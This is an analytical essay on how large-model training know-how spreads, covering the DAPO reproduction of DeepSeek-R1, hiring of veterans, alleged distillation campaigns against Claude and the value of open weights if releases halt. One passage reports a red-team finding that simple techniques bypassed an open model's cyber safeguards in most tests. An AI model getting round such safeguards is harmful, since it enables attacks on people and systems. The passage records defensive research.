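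One of these groups, from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, described its work in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The group started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model. DeepSeek had applied its own reinforcement learning to the same model and reported a score of 47 on AIME 2024. Yu and colleagues' first attempt, with plain GRPO, scored 30. After five successive fixes, they reached 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

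| Version | AIME 2024 score | What probably happened to the missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 | DeepSeek may not have needed it |
| Let unlikely tokens become likely faster | 38 | DeepSeek knew that this setting mattered |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 | Unknown; possibly a new idea |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | Perhaps thought obvious |
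| Skip questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 | Unknown; possibly a new idea |
| DeepSeek's reported result | 47 | |

The length limit caused trouble because the software cut off long answers and then penalized the model for them, even when the reasoning was sound. Yu and colleagues first ignored these answers, then added a small penalty that grew over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit of 20,480. DeepSeek trained the larger model R1-Zero with a limit of 32,768 tokens, which it later doubled. If it used similarly high limits for the 32-billion-parameter model, it would have cut off fewer answers and might never have noticed the problem, in which case it could not have warned others about it.

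The second repair changed the clip ratio, which limits how much one update can alter a token's probability. At the usual value of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Promising but unlikely tokens therefore stay unlikely, and the model's answers soon become almost identical. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28. DeepSeek later published a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which it reports a clip ratio of 10 for the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning and warns that a lower value can make the model worse. At a ratio of 10, a probability of 1% could rise to 11%.

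DeepSeek must have known which clip ratio it used, so it was explicit knowledge inside the company. DeepSeek may have withheld the number or just not bothered to include it. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data, after comments from *Nature*'s reviewers, one of whom was Tunstall. If the clip ratio was among those details, a reviewer's comment was enough to get it. But a critic complained in Springer Nature Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that the main text describes the training data in only one sentence.

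DeepSeek seems to have thought the weighting of tokens was obvious. In the original GRPO, each answer counts equally, so a token in a 10,000-token answer has a hundredth of the influence of a token in a 100-token answer. As a result, long answers full of nonsense are penalized too little. The formula in DeepSeek's revised report treats each answer as a unit and does not show how its tokens share the weight. Readers who knew the earlier GRPO paper would naturally have used the weighting given there.

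In the last repair, Yu and colleagues discarded questions whose 16 answers were all right or all wrong, and drew new ones until each batch was full. Every reward for such a question equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it. DeepSeek's description of how it sampled answers does not include this step. DeepSeek may have achieved a similar effect by choosing questions of the right difficulty, or Yu's group may have found an improvement that DeepSeek lacked.

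The repairs are therefore one set of changes that was enough to match DeepSeek, but not necessarily the details DeepSeek left out. The two teams sometimes made opposite choices. DeepSeek kept a small penalty to stop R1 from drifting too far from a reference copy, which it updated every 400 steps, while Yu and colleagues removed the penalty.

The individual scores are also uncertain. Yu and colleagues added the repairs in a fixed order, so the eight-point gain from the last one may depend on the others. They averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces random variation in the model's answers but not in its training. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, about the difference between 47 and 50. The 17-point gap between plain GRPO and DeepSeek's result is harder to explain by chance, and Yu and colleagues cite other groups that had similar trouble.

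The first result supports Collins's side of the main dispute, because a strong team followed the published method and fell well short. But less than two months after DeepSeek's report, the same team had closed the gap by studying its own training runs and correcting the method, and its paper mentions no help from DeepSeek. It then released its code and data, so others could start from the corrected version.

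The supplement to the Nature paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) compares GRPO with an older method called PPO. On a mathematics test, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its λ parameter set to 0.95, the default in most public versions, but almost as well with λ set to 1.0. A team that had tried only the default could easily have concluded that PPO was a poor method.

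*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (May 2025) surveys attempts to reproduce R1. Most projects in its reinforcement learning table used GRPO with simple rewards for correct answers, often combined with a reward for the right format. Several started from the small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, so they built on a capability already present in the released weights. Xiaomi started from its own base model, which is closer to rebuilding that capability. At the smallest scale, a project called TinyZero reproduced some of R1's characteristic behaviour for under $30, according to Hugging Face's first-week report.

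### What fully open projects add

All these attempts would have been easier with DeepSeek's code, data and logs. Fully open projects publish most of these materials for their own models. Besides Olmo 3, these projects include Marin, which launched at Stanford University in 2025 and published its experiments as they ran, including failed ones. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 65-billion-parameter model unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Its engineers trained it on 480 processors, had hardware trouble almost every week and saved 360 checkpoints.

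Outsiders can use such checkpoints to find out whether their own training run is on course, as SmolLM3's engineers did with SmolLM2's. Hugging Face recommends asking the developers of open models for them. Comparing a run with these checkpoints gives a newcomer a substitute for an experienced engineer's sense of how well a model should be doing at a given point in training. The comparison works only if the two models and their data are fairly similar.

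Checkpoints also reduce the compute needed for experiments. To test new data for the later stages of training, SmolLM3's engineers took a checkpoint from around 7 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, less than half a per cent of the full run. Anyone with a public checkpoint and the matching data can do the same. A university group could learn this way how a large model responds to different data without paying for a large run, but it would not learn how to train a model through the first 7 trillion tokens.

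Argonne's models are a useful test of how much a new project can achieve with public software and other teams' experience. The laboratory adapted TorchTitan, a free training program from the PyTorch developers, to its own supercomputer, which uses Intel processors instead of the more common Nvidia ones. By August 2026 it had finished two training runs of a 2-billion-parameter model, the longer on 7.77 trillion tokens. Two runs with 20 billion parameters were under way, 13% and 3% complete.

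Training at 80 billion parameters failed almost at once. Foreman tried three optimizers, and training broke down at step 5, 9 or 14, depending on the optimizer. The one that failed first had looked the safest in a preliminary test. He blames a problem with low-precision arithmetic at that size and recommends a slower start and tighter limits on each update. The Argonne engineers had probably read about both remedies, which are standard, but they had to find out that this model on this machine needed more than the usual amount.

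Foreman expects some of the lessons to help other teams: keeping spare machines and restarting automatically, judging a model by its test scores as well as its error, and checking that the software gives exactly the same results after each update. He tells those teams to work out for themselves how the processors should communicate, whether to use certain ways of speeding up the code, and which optimizer stays stable in low precision. Argonne's experience doesn't fully fit either prediction about public recipes. Argonne avoided much of the manual work that Meta's engineers did in 2021, but it still met a kind of failure that the earlier reports describe.

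The clearest test would be for outsiders to repeat a whole run from the original code and data, without help. None of the efforts described above did that. Open-R1 and DAPO began with pretrained weights, Meta had to assemble its own data to imitate GPT-3, and Argonne was training its own models. There is little financial incentive to run such a test. Repeating SmolLM3's main run would take 276,480 processor-hours, or about $550,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, and would produce a model that anyone can already download for free. Hugging Face itself warns readers against using months of computing to make something that already exists.

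A partial repeat would be much cheaper. Training on the first trillion of SmolLM3's 11 trillion tokens would take about 25,000 processor-hours, or $50,000 at the same price. If the project had published checkpoints from that stretch, an outside team could compare its own model with them during training. The run would be long enough to expose a fault like the one in the random seeds and to show whether the team could start training properly. It would not test whether the team could deal with a failure like Muon's, which came after 1.1 trillion tokens.

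## Whether capability spreads only when people move

When SmolLM3's training error became noisy, its engineers suspected the data shuffling because they remembered a similar bug from years before. A laboratory without such experience can try to hire people who have it. If the skill of training large models stays with people, laboratories that recruit from a leading team should catch up with it, while those that only read its papers should lag behind.

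### Laboratories that veterans built

The French company Mistral AI fits this prediction well. Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to found it in April 2023. Lample and Lacroix had worked on Meta's first Llama model. That September the company released Mistral 7B, which beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in Mistral's own tests at little more than half the size. Five months is fast, and the founders' experience presumably helped. But they could also read Meta's published papers, and nobody knows how long an equally funded team without their experience would have taken.

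Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, with a founding team that included people from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Its first model came out in November and scored below GPT-4. In February 2025 its third, Grok 3, took first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. By then xAI had built one of the largest computing clusters in the world. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its size, so the cluster may explain more of its success than the founders' skill does.

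To rebuild an existing laboratory, Meta invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI in June 2025, hired its head, Alexandr Wang, and began recruiting researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Ten months later Epoch AI still thought it too early to judge the results. In August 2026 Meta released the weights of its Muse Glimmer model and highlighted its use of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Even a very high score for that model would not show how much the new staff had contributed.

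Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in 2025, also had plenty of veterans. It nevertheless used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to write some of the early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Its staff could probably have produced the data another way, but using the available Chinese model saved them the work.

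### What companies do to keep people

Companies and governments believe that employees can take something valuable with them when they leave. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recalls the case. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied the allegation.

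These cases are weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than they seem. The Google prosecution and the suit against the engineer were about files, which are explicit knowledge that the owner had withheld. If files were useless without the people who wrote them, neither company would have had much reason to worry about a copy. The suit against OpenAI fits Collins's view better because it was about hiring, but an employee can also remember an ordinary secret that is easy to put into words.

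Travel restrictions raise the same difficulty. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the investment firm behind the company was holding their passports. An employer might do this to stop rivals from hiring its engineers for their judgement, or to stop the engineers from revealing something as simple as a single number in conversation.

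Pay shows more directly how much companies value people. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But most of these recruits are early in their careers, so the companies must be paying largely for ability rather than experience with earlier frontier models. A premium for veterans would be better evidence that companies value that experience. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which suggests that the premium for a few people is very large.

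### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

DeepSeek is the best-documented case against the view that capability spreads only when people move. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the 223 people named on the company's first five papers and found institutional records for 201 of them. Of these, 111 had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions, and 49 had at some point belonged to an American one, 31 of them for just a year.

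Those 49 people had links to 65 American institutions, most of them universities. Google is the only leading AI developer among them, with one author. DeepSeek therefore seems to have matched some of the best American models of the time with hardly anyone who had helped build them.

The data has obvious errors, though. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a public index of research that can confuse people who share a name. Their list of American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and a maker of fuel cells, which are unlikely employers for people who train language models. They also have DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, which doesn't match published accounts of his life. These errors would exaggerate the foreign experience of DeepSeek's researchers. Other gaps could understate it, because an index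 of publications would miss time spent at a secretive company without publishing, and a "Chinese" career could include work at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing.

Zegart and Johnston stress that the researchers they studied were not beginners. Their median number of citations was 249, compared with 338 for contributors to a report on OpenAI's o1 model, and those with American experience were among the most cited. Zegart and Johnston describe the return of researchers to China as a one-way transfer of knowledge. That may be right, but a year at an American university mostly teaches people how to do research, not how OpenAI trains a model. Carrigan found a similar pattern of study abroad and return in successful nuclear programmes.

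The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations were known, 145 had wholly Chinese careers, a share that had barely changed. Thirty-one people had worked on all seven papers, the same number as had worked on all five a year earlier, so the core of the team seems to have stayed largely intact.

This is strong evidence against the claim that a laboratory must hire from the leading laboratories to approach their capability. It is much weaker evidence against Collins's wider position, because DeepSeek's researchers belonged to the same international field as their rivals and could also learn from their own colleagues.

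### Practice on smaller models

DeepSeek's staff had also trained several models before the ones that made the company famous. The abstracts that Zegart and Johnston reprint show how quickly the models grew.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 67 billion | 2 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 8.1 trillion |
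| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | Continued from a V2 checkpoint | 6 trillion more |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion |

DeepSeek's engineers tried out V3's main design features in V2 first. They then trained V3 without having to go back to an earlier checkpoint, whereas Meta's engineers did so repeatedly when they trained OPT. Hugging Face advises new teams to work up from smaller models in this way. DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and released it a month after V3.

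If practice explains DeepSeek's success, the skill may well have been tacit and may have stayed with the 31 people who worked on every paper, but they didn't need to get it from anyone at OpenAI. DeepSeek's success is therefore evidence against the claim that capability spreads only when people move, but not against the claim that skill stays with people.

Open publications helped too. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months even though DeepMind had released little information. Several laboratories also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But developers still need to run their own experiments. Epoch AI found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI used much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which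 they probably would not have done if they could have copied everything they needed.

Epoch AI regards computing power as the biggest factor overall. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But computing power alone does not explain DeepSeek's performance. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, a tenth of its very rough guess for OpenAI's o1.

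### What distillation passes on

Distillation offers a way to gain a capability without the staff, the code or even the weights of the model that has it. In the technique that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's, training reduces

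−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ.

The companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal enough for outsiders to train a student model on the teacher's full probabilities, as Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* An outsider sees only the token t that the teacher outputs, and trains the student to reduce −log qₜ, where qₜ is the probability the student gives that token. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The original method passes on all three numbers at once, but an outsider would have to sample the teacher's output many times to estimate them. Training on the output alone still works well, because a teacher can generate millions of worked answers.

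Distillation transfers the teacher model's behaviour to the student, but the people training the student don't learn the teacher's learning rate, its training data or which experiments failed. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers, the student scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics problems, compared with 79.8% for R1. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%. Epoch AI thinks distillation may let a developer reach a given level of capability with several times less computing, though it calls the evidence patchy.

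Distillation takes some skill. Lambert notes that a stronger teacher's answers sometimes make the student worse, and researchers have to work out why case by case. He also points out that the best models now need large amounts of reinforcement learning. Another model's answers cannot replace the student's own attempts, so a company that distils must still build and run that part of the training itself.

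### The allegations and the replies

Soon after R1 appeared in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, saying it had extracted reasoning that OpenAI normally hides from users. DeepSeek's researchers later told *Nature*'s reviewers that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that they had trained its base model on web pages, some of which would have contained AI-generated text. In February 2026, OpenAI told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on OpenAI's work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026).

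The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made more detailed accusations against three Chinese companies. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

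Lambert thought the DeepSeek exchanges were too few to affect its next model much. For the other two companies, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. At the same length, DeepSeek's exchanges would total about 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. That is small for a whole model, but it might still have helped with a narrow skill, since Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1.

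In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 and of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop. China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice was common in both countries, according to the introduction to CSET's translation of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

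Three American security agencies made the most sweeping accusation on 8 September 2026, against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Caixin Global's summary of their advisory, the agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They alleged that DeepSeek had used it to make training data for R1, and that Moonshot had used outputs from GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). On 30 September, OpenAI also publicly accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

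OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in making these accusations, because they compete with the accused companies and Anthropic campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. Their account records may well show that the exchanges took place, but cannot show how much the exchanges improved the resulting models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about the published figures. The researcher Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, thinks that distillation helps Chinese laboratories but is far from the main driver of their progress.

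Distillation is unlikely to fully explain R1, because other groups, including the DAPO team, got similar gains from reinforcement learning on public models.

### The company that reportedly refused to distil

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the closest comparison case. Pekingnology's *ByteDance's Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises a Chinese journalist's account, based on anonymous sources. In 2023 the company told its model builders not to train on text written by GPT. It later tested its models' answers for similarity to GPT's, partly to catch data annotators who might have been secretly using GPT.

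Researchers at Seed, ByteDance's AI laboratory, reportedly asked for an exception after DeepSeek released R1, again when American laboratories got much better chips, and again after Kimi K3. The last time, they offered to use only open-weight models as teachers and to run them on ByteDance's own servers. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, refused this too and said Seed could accept being behind for a while.

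Seed had more staff and money than Moonshot but no language model of comparable standing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Seed also had an experienced leader in Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google who joined in early 2025 to run its basic research. ByteDance's engineers had helped to develop DAPO, so they could clearly repair a published method. If Moonshot did distil on the scale alleged, the comparison suggests that distillation can matter more than a larger staff, a bigger budget or an experienced leader.

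One pair of companies cannot prove much. The refusal may not have been as complete as the story suggests. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026) points out that the original report did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation. ByteDance may also be behind for a less flattering reason. A former ByteDance engineer, quoted in Index.vn's *Former ByteDance engineer says China's AI industry remains far behind the US*, said that Google could complete a full round of training in three months, while ByteDance probably needed six. Over two years, that would give Google's engineers eight rounds of practice and ByteDance's four.

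Moonshot, too, is a weak example of a laboratory without veterans, because its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Google Brain. If the White House is right about the servers in Thailand, Moonshot also had better chips than its rivals thought.

### What could separate the causes

The effects of hiring, computing power and distillation on a laboratory's rank are hard to separate. A company that can afford famous researchers can also afford more processors, and Meta and xAI paid for both. A company with too few processors has more reason to distil. Researchers could compare the progress of a laboratory that hired veterans with that of a similar laboratory that did not, but both would need to have increased their computing by the same amount, and companies rarely publish those figures.

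A successful crackdown on distillation would be a natural test of whether the accused companies already have the skill to keep pace on their own. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as Moonshot and milder for large ones with their own data. If the companies kept pace after being cut off, that would suggest they already had the skill, but they could also have learned from each other's open models. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that these models are now good enough to serve as teachers, which makes it harder to tell where a capability came from.

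A cleaner experiment could give twenty teams of competent programmers who had never trained a large model the same processors, papers and code. Five teams would work beside a veteran, five would get a stronger model's answers to train on, five would get both and five neither. Twenty runs the size of SmolLM3's first trillion tokens, at about $50,000 each, would cost about $1 million in computing. The organisers would then take away the veterans and the answers and ask every team to train a different kind of model. Collins would expect the teams that had worked with a veteran to keep their advantage, and the teams that had only had the answers to lose theirs.

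## What released weights are worth if the releases stop

Supporters of open weights often describe them as protection against a few companies or governments holding all advanced AI. A downloaded model protects its owners against losing access, because nobody can take the file back, but it doesn't protect them from falling far behind if people stop publishing better ones.

### The argument about power

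Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues for open models in the company's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). His examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. He writes that none of these people could have rented what they needed: "They own it, and that is the whole idea." He compares AI to the early web, where in his account one company tried to control how people reached it and an open community stopped it. Casper and colleagues write that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

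Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, takes the opposite view. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, quotes his argument that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which Ball called "a dystopian hellscape". Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, make a narrower complaint about an open-weight model from Z.ai that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers conclude that the release gives malicious users much more capability, though they accept that it also helps defenders.

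Ball and the Anthropic researchers work for companies that sell closed models, and Mozilla has long promoted open software, so none of them is neutral, but they all assume that open weights spread power. According to Interconnects, the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". If so, open weights may spread power only to a limited extent, because they limit what the leading companies can charge for established tasks but don't remove their advantage on new ones.

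### How far behind, and who publishes

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December because 29 days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true delay is probably longer.

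The answer also depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. One possible explanation is that open-weight developers prepare more for the public tests. For cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, used GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The UK's AI Security Institute had measured four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

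Few organisations train models at this level and publish them. The main ones are Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax in China, and a handful of American companies such as Amazon. Mozilla reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many hosts, eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of the eight.

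One government could therefore stop most of the releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that Beijing could do this. In July, Beijing discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover running restricted models on servers abroad, but not using them through a website or app. They would also exempt anything already public, and the ministry promised simpler licences for open-source exports.

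The proposal has not stopped the releases. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had reportedly registered to go on releasing models openly (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Webster suggests Beijing might want the releases to continue because open models win goodwill abroad, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and let foreign companies supply processors that Chinese developers lack. But a company can stop or limit open releases without a government order. Moonshot already requires large-scale users of Kimi K3 to buy a commercial licence, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026).

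If the Chinese companies alone stopped releasing weights, the loss might be modest. Raschka's figures imply that closed developers took 84 days to get from Ergo's level to Kimi K3.1 Pro's. An American developer that kept the same pace could publish a model as good as K3.1 Pro in about three months, though by then closed models would have been at that level for six months.

### One month, one year, three years

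Suppose instead that every leading open-weight developer, Chinese and American, had stopped publishing weights and technical reports on 3 December 2026. They also no longer help outside hosts, but they still train models for their own use. Existing copies remain legal, and small fully open projects such as Olmo and Marin continue. The recipient is a group of universities with a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro and enough processors to run it. Its engineers have fine-tuned models but have never trained a large one.

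After a month the universities have lost very little, although their model is about four months behind. They can't rebuild Kimi, but they couldn't do that before the halt either. They can still check their set-up with Moonshot's public tests, though they have nobody at Moonshot to ask if they find a fault in a template. They can also fine-tune the model as before. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reports Alibaba's claim that people have made more than 300,000 models from its Qwen family, and much of that work presumably needed no help from Alibaba.

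Many recipients struggle to use released models even while releases continue. In Mozilla's survey, developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into production than closed ones. Mozilla blames a lack of tools, but the most common complaint among the 1,411 developers was the cost of infrastructure, at 27%. 23% cited difficult deployment, 22% a lack of specialised support, and only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

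After a year the model is 15 months behind. The file produces the same output as before, but programmers keep changing the software that runs it. Somebody has to maintain the code that lets new versions of vLLM or SGLang run Kimi on new processors, and volunteers may lose interest in an ageing model. The universities can keep using the old software, but any security holes that people find in it would remain.

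They may also miss the smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. But the companies that publish large models often make the small ones too. Alibaba, for example, planned to publish 27-billion- and 2.4-trillion-parameter versions of Qwen3.8 (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). The universities would have to distil their own small models from Kimi, which they could probably do.

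Rebuilding might get easier with time. If the computing needed for a given level of performance went on halving every eight months, then after t months the universities would need a fraction

2^(−t/8)

of the original amount to match Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is about 35% after one year and 4% after three. But the fall comes from better methods, which outsiders can use only if they learn of them. Under this scenario many of the companies that find those methods keep them secret, so costs would fall more slowly for the universities than for the companies.

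After three years the model would be 39 months behind. The universities would be in roughly the position of someone today whose best model was GPT-4, the leading closed model of September 2023. Such a model is still useful for summarising documents or answering routine questions, and Mozilla estimates that the price of running one has fallen about sixtyfold in 45 months. But its owner could hardly counterbalance a company with the latest Claude or GPT. If AI progress slowed sharply, the old model would keep more of its value.

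The universities could still adapt Kimi after three years, although they might first have to move it to new hardware. Whether they could rebuild it would depend on what they had done in the meantime. None of their engineers would have seen a large training run if they had only run the model, but they would have completed twelve small runs if they had followed Hugging Face's advice to train a small model every quarter.

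### Whether anyone would forget

Uninvention, in MacKenzie and Spinardi's sense, requires everyone to stop making the technology. In this scenario, closed developers and the companies that have stopped publishing still train large models, so the skill survives, but only inside organisations that do not share it. For anyone worried about concentrated power, this is worse than uninvention, because nobody has an advantage if the skill is lost everywhere.

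The skill could fade outside those organisations within a few years, because people's knowledge goes out of date even if they remember all of it. An engineer who last trained a model in 2026 might know little about the processors and methods of 2029. Ritchie argues that the materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs of a nuclear weapons complex hold together only while people keep funding it, training recruits and writing manuals. Open model training also needs budgets, machines, teams and a belief that publishing is worthwhile. A rich government that lost its AI engineers could probably recover the skill, just as a determined one could rebuild nuclear weapons.

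The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for materials. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and a frontier model needs thousands of advanced processors. The United States restricts sales of those processors to China, but people in most countries can rent them by the hour, which they can't do with plutonium.

The comparison is weaker for secrecy, because governments classified bomb designs from the start, whereas AI developers have already published a lot of code and many papers. A halt would not remove these from circulation, and China's proposed controls exempt them (Xinhua, *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies*, 2026).

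Machine learning engineers would also get more feedback than weapons designers do under a test ban. A test ban stops designers from running their experiments, but a halt in releases would not stop anyone with a few processors from training small models. Feedback would be almost as rare only for the largest runs.

The biggest difference from a stored warhead is that a saved model can help to preserve the skill of making models. In 2029 the universities could still use Kimi to write training code, search a log for errors or explain a technique from 2026. AI agents can already fill many of the gaps in published papers. But Kimi would have no information about the companies' later discoveries unless somebody published them. Existing tests also don't show whether agents can supply the judgement that a months-long training run requires. The companies would have much better agents by then too, so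 AI could preserve the skill among outsiders while the companies moved further ahead.

### Passing on skill as well as files

Developers and governments could prepare for a halt in releases by passing on more than weights. They could share knowledge that developers withhold and help people learn skills that nobody has managed to write down.

| Measure | Missing knowledge it could supply | What a recipient would still lack | Can the provider choose who benefits? |
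|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Relational: faults, restarts and changes of mind that papers omit | The ability to recognise the same fault in a different run | Not after publication |
| Intermediate checkpoints | A substitute for an expert's sense of how well a model should be doing at each stage | An explanation of why a run has fallen behind | Not after publication |
| The Open Source AI Definition | Withheld: training code and details of the data | Anything the makers can't state or haven't noticed | Not after publication |
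| Joint projects | Relational: details that one partner thinks too obvious to mention | Experience of the jobs that other partners did | Yes |
| Staff exchanges | Relational and collective: a laboratory's habits and standards | The skills of colleagues who stayed behind | Yes |
| Public computing for practice runs | Judgement that people gain by training models themselves | Experience at scales the programme can't afford | Yes |

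The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. It requires developers to release the weights and the complete code for training and running the model, and to describe the data in enough detail for "a skilled person" to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the required information about data. Full compliance would therefore reveal a lot that companies now withhold. But rebuilding a system this way still relies on skilled people, who might be hard to find outside the companies after a long halt.

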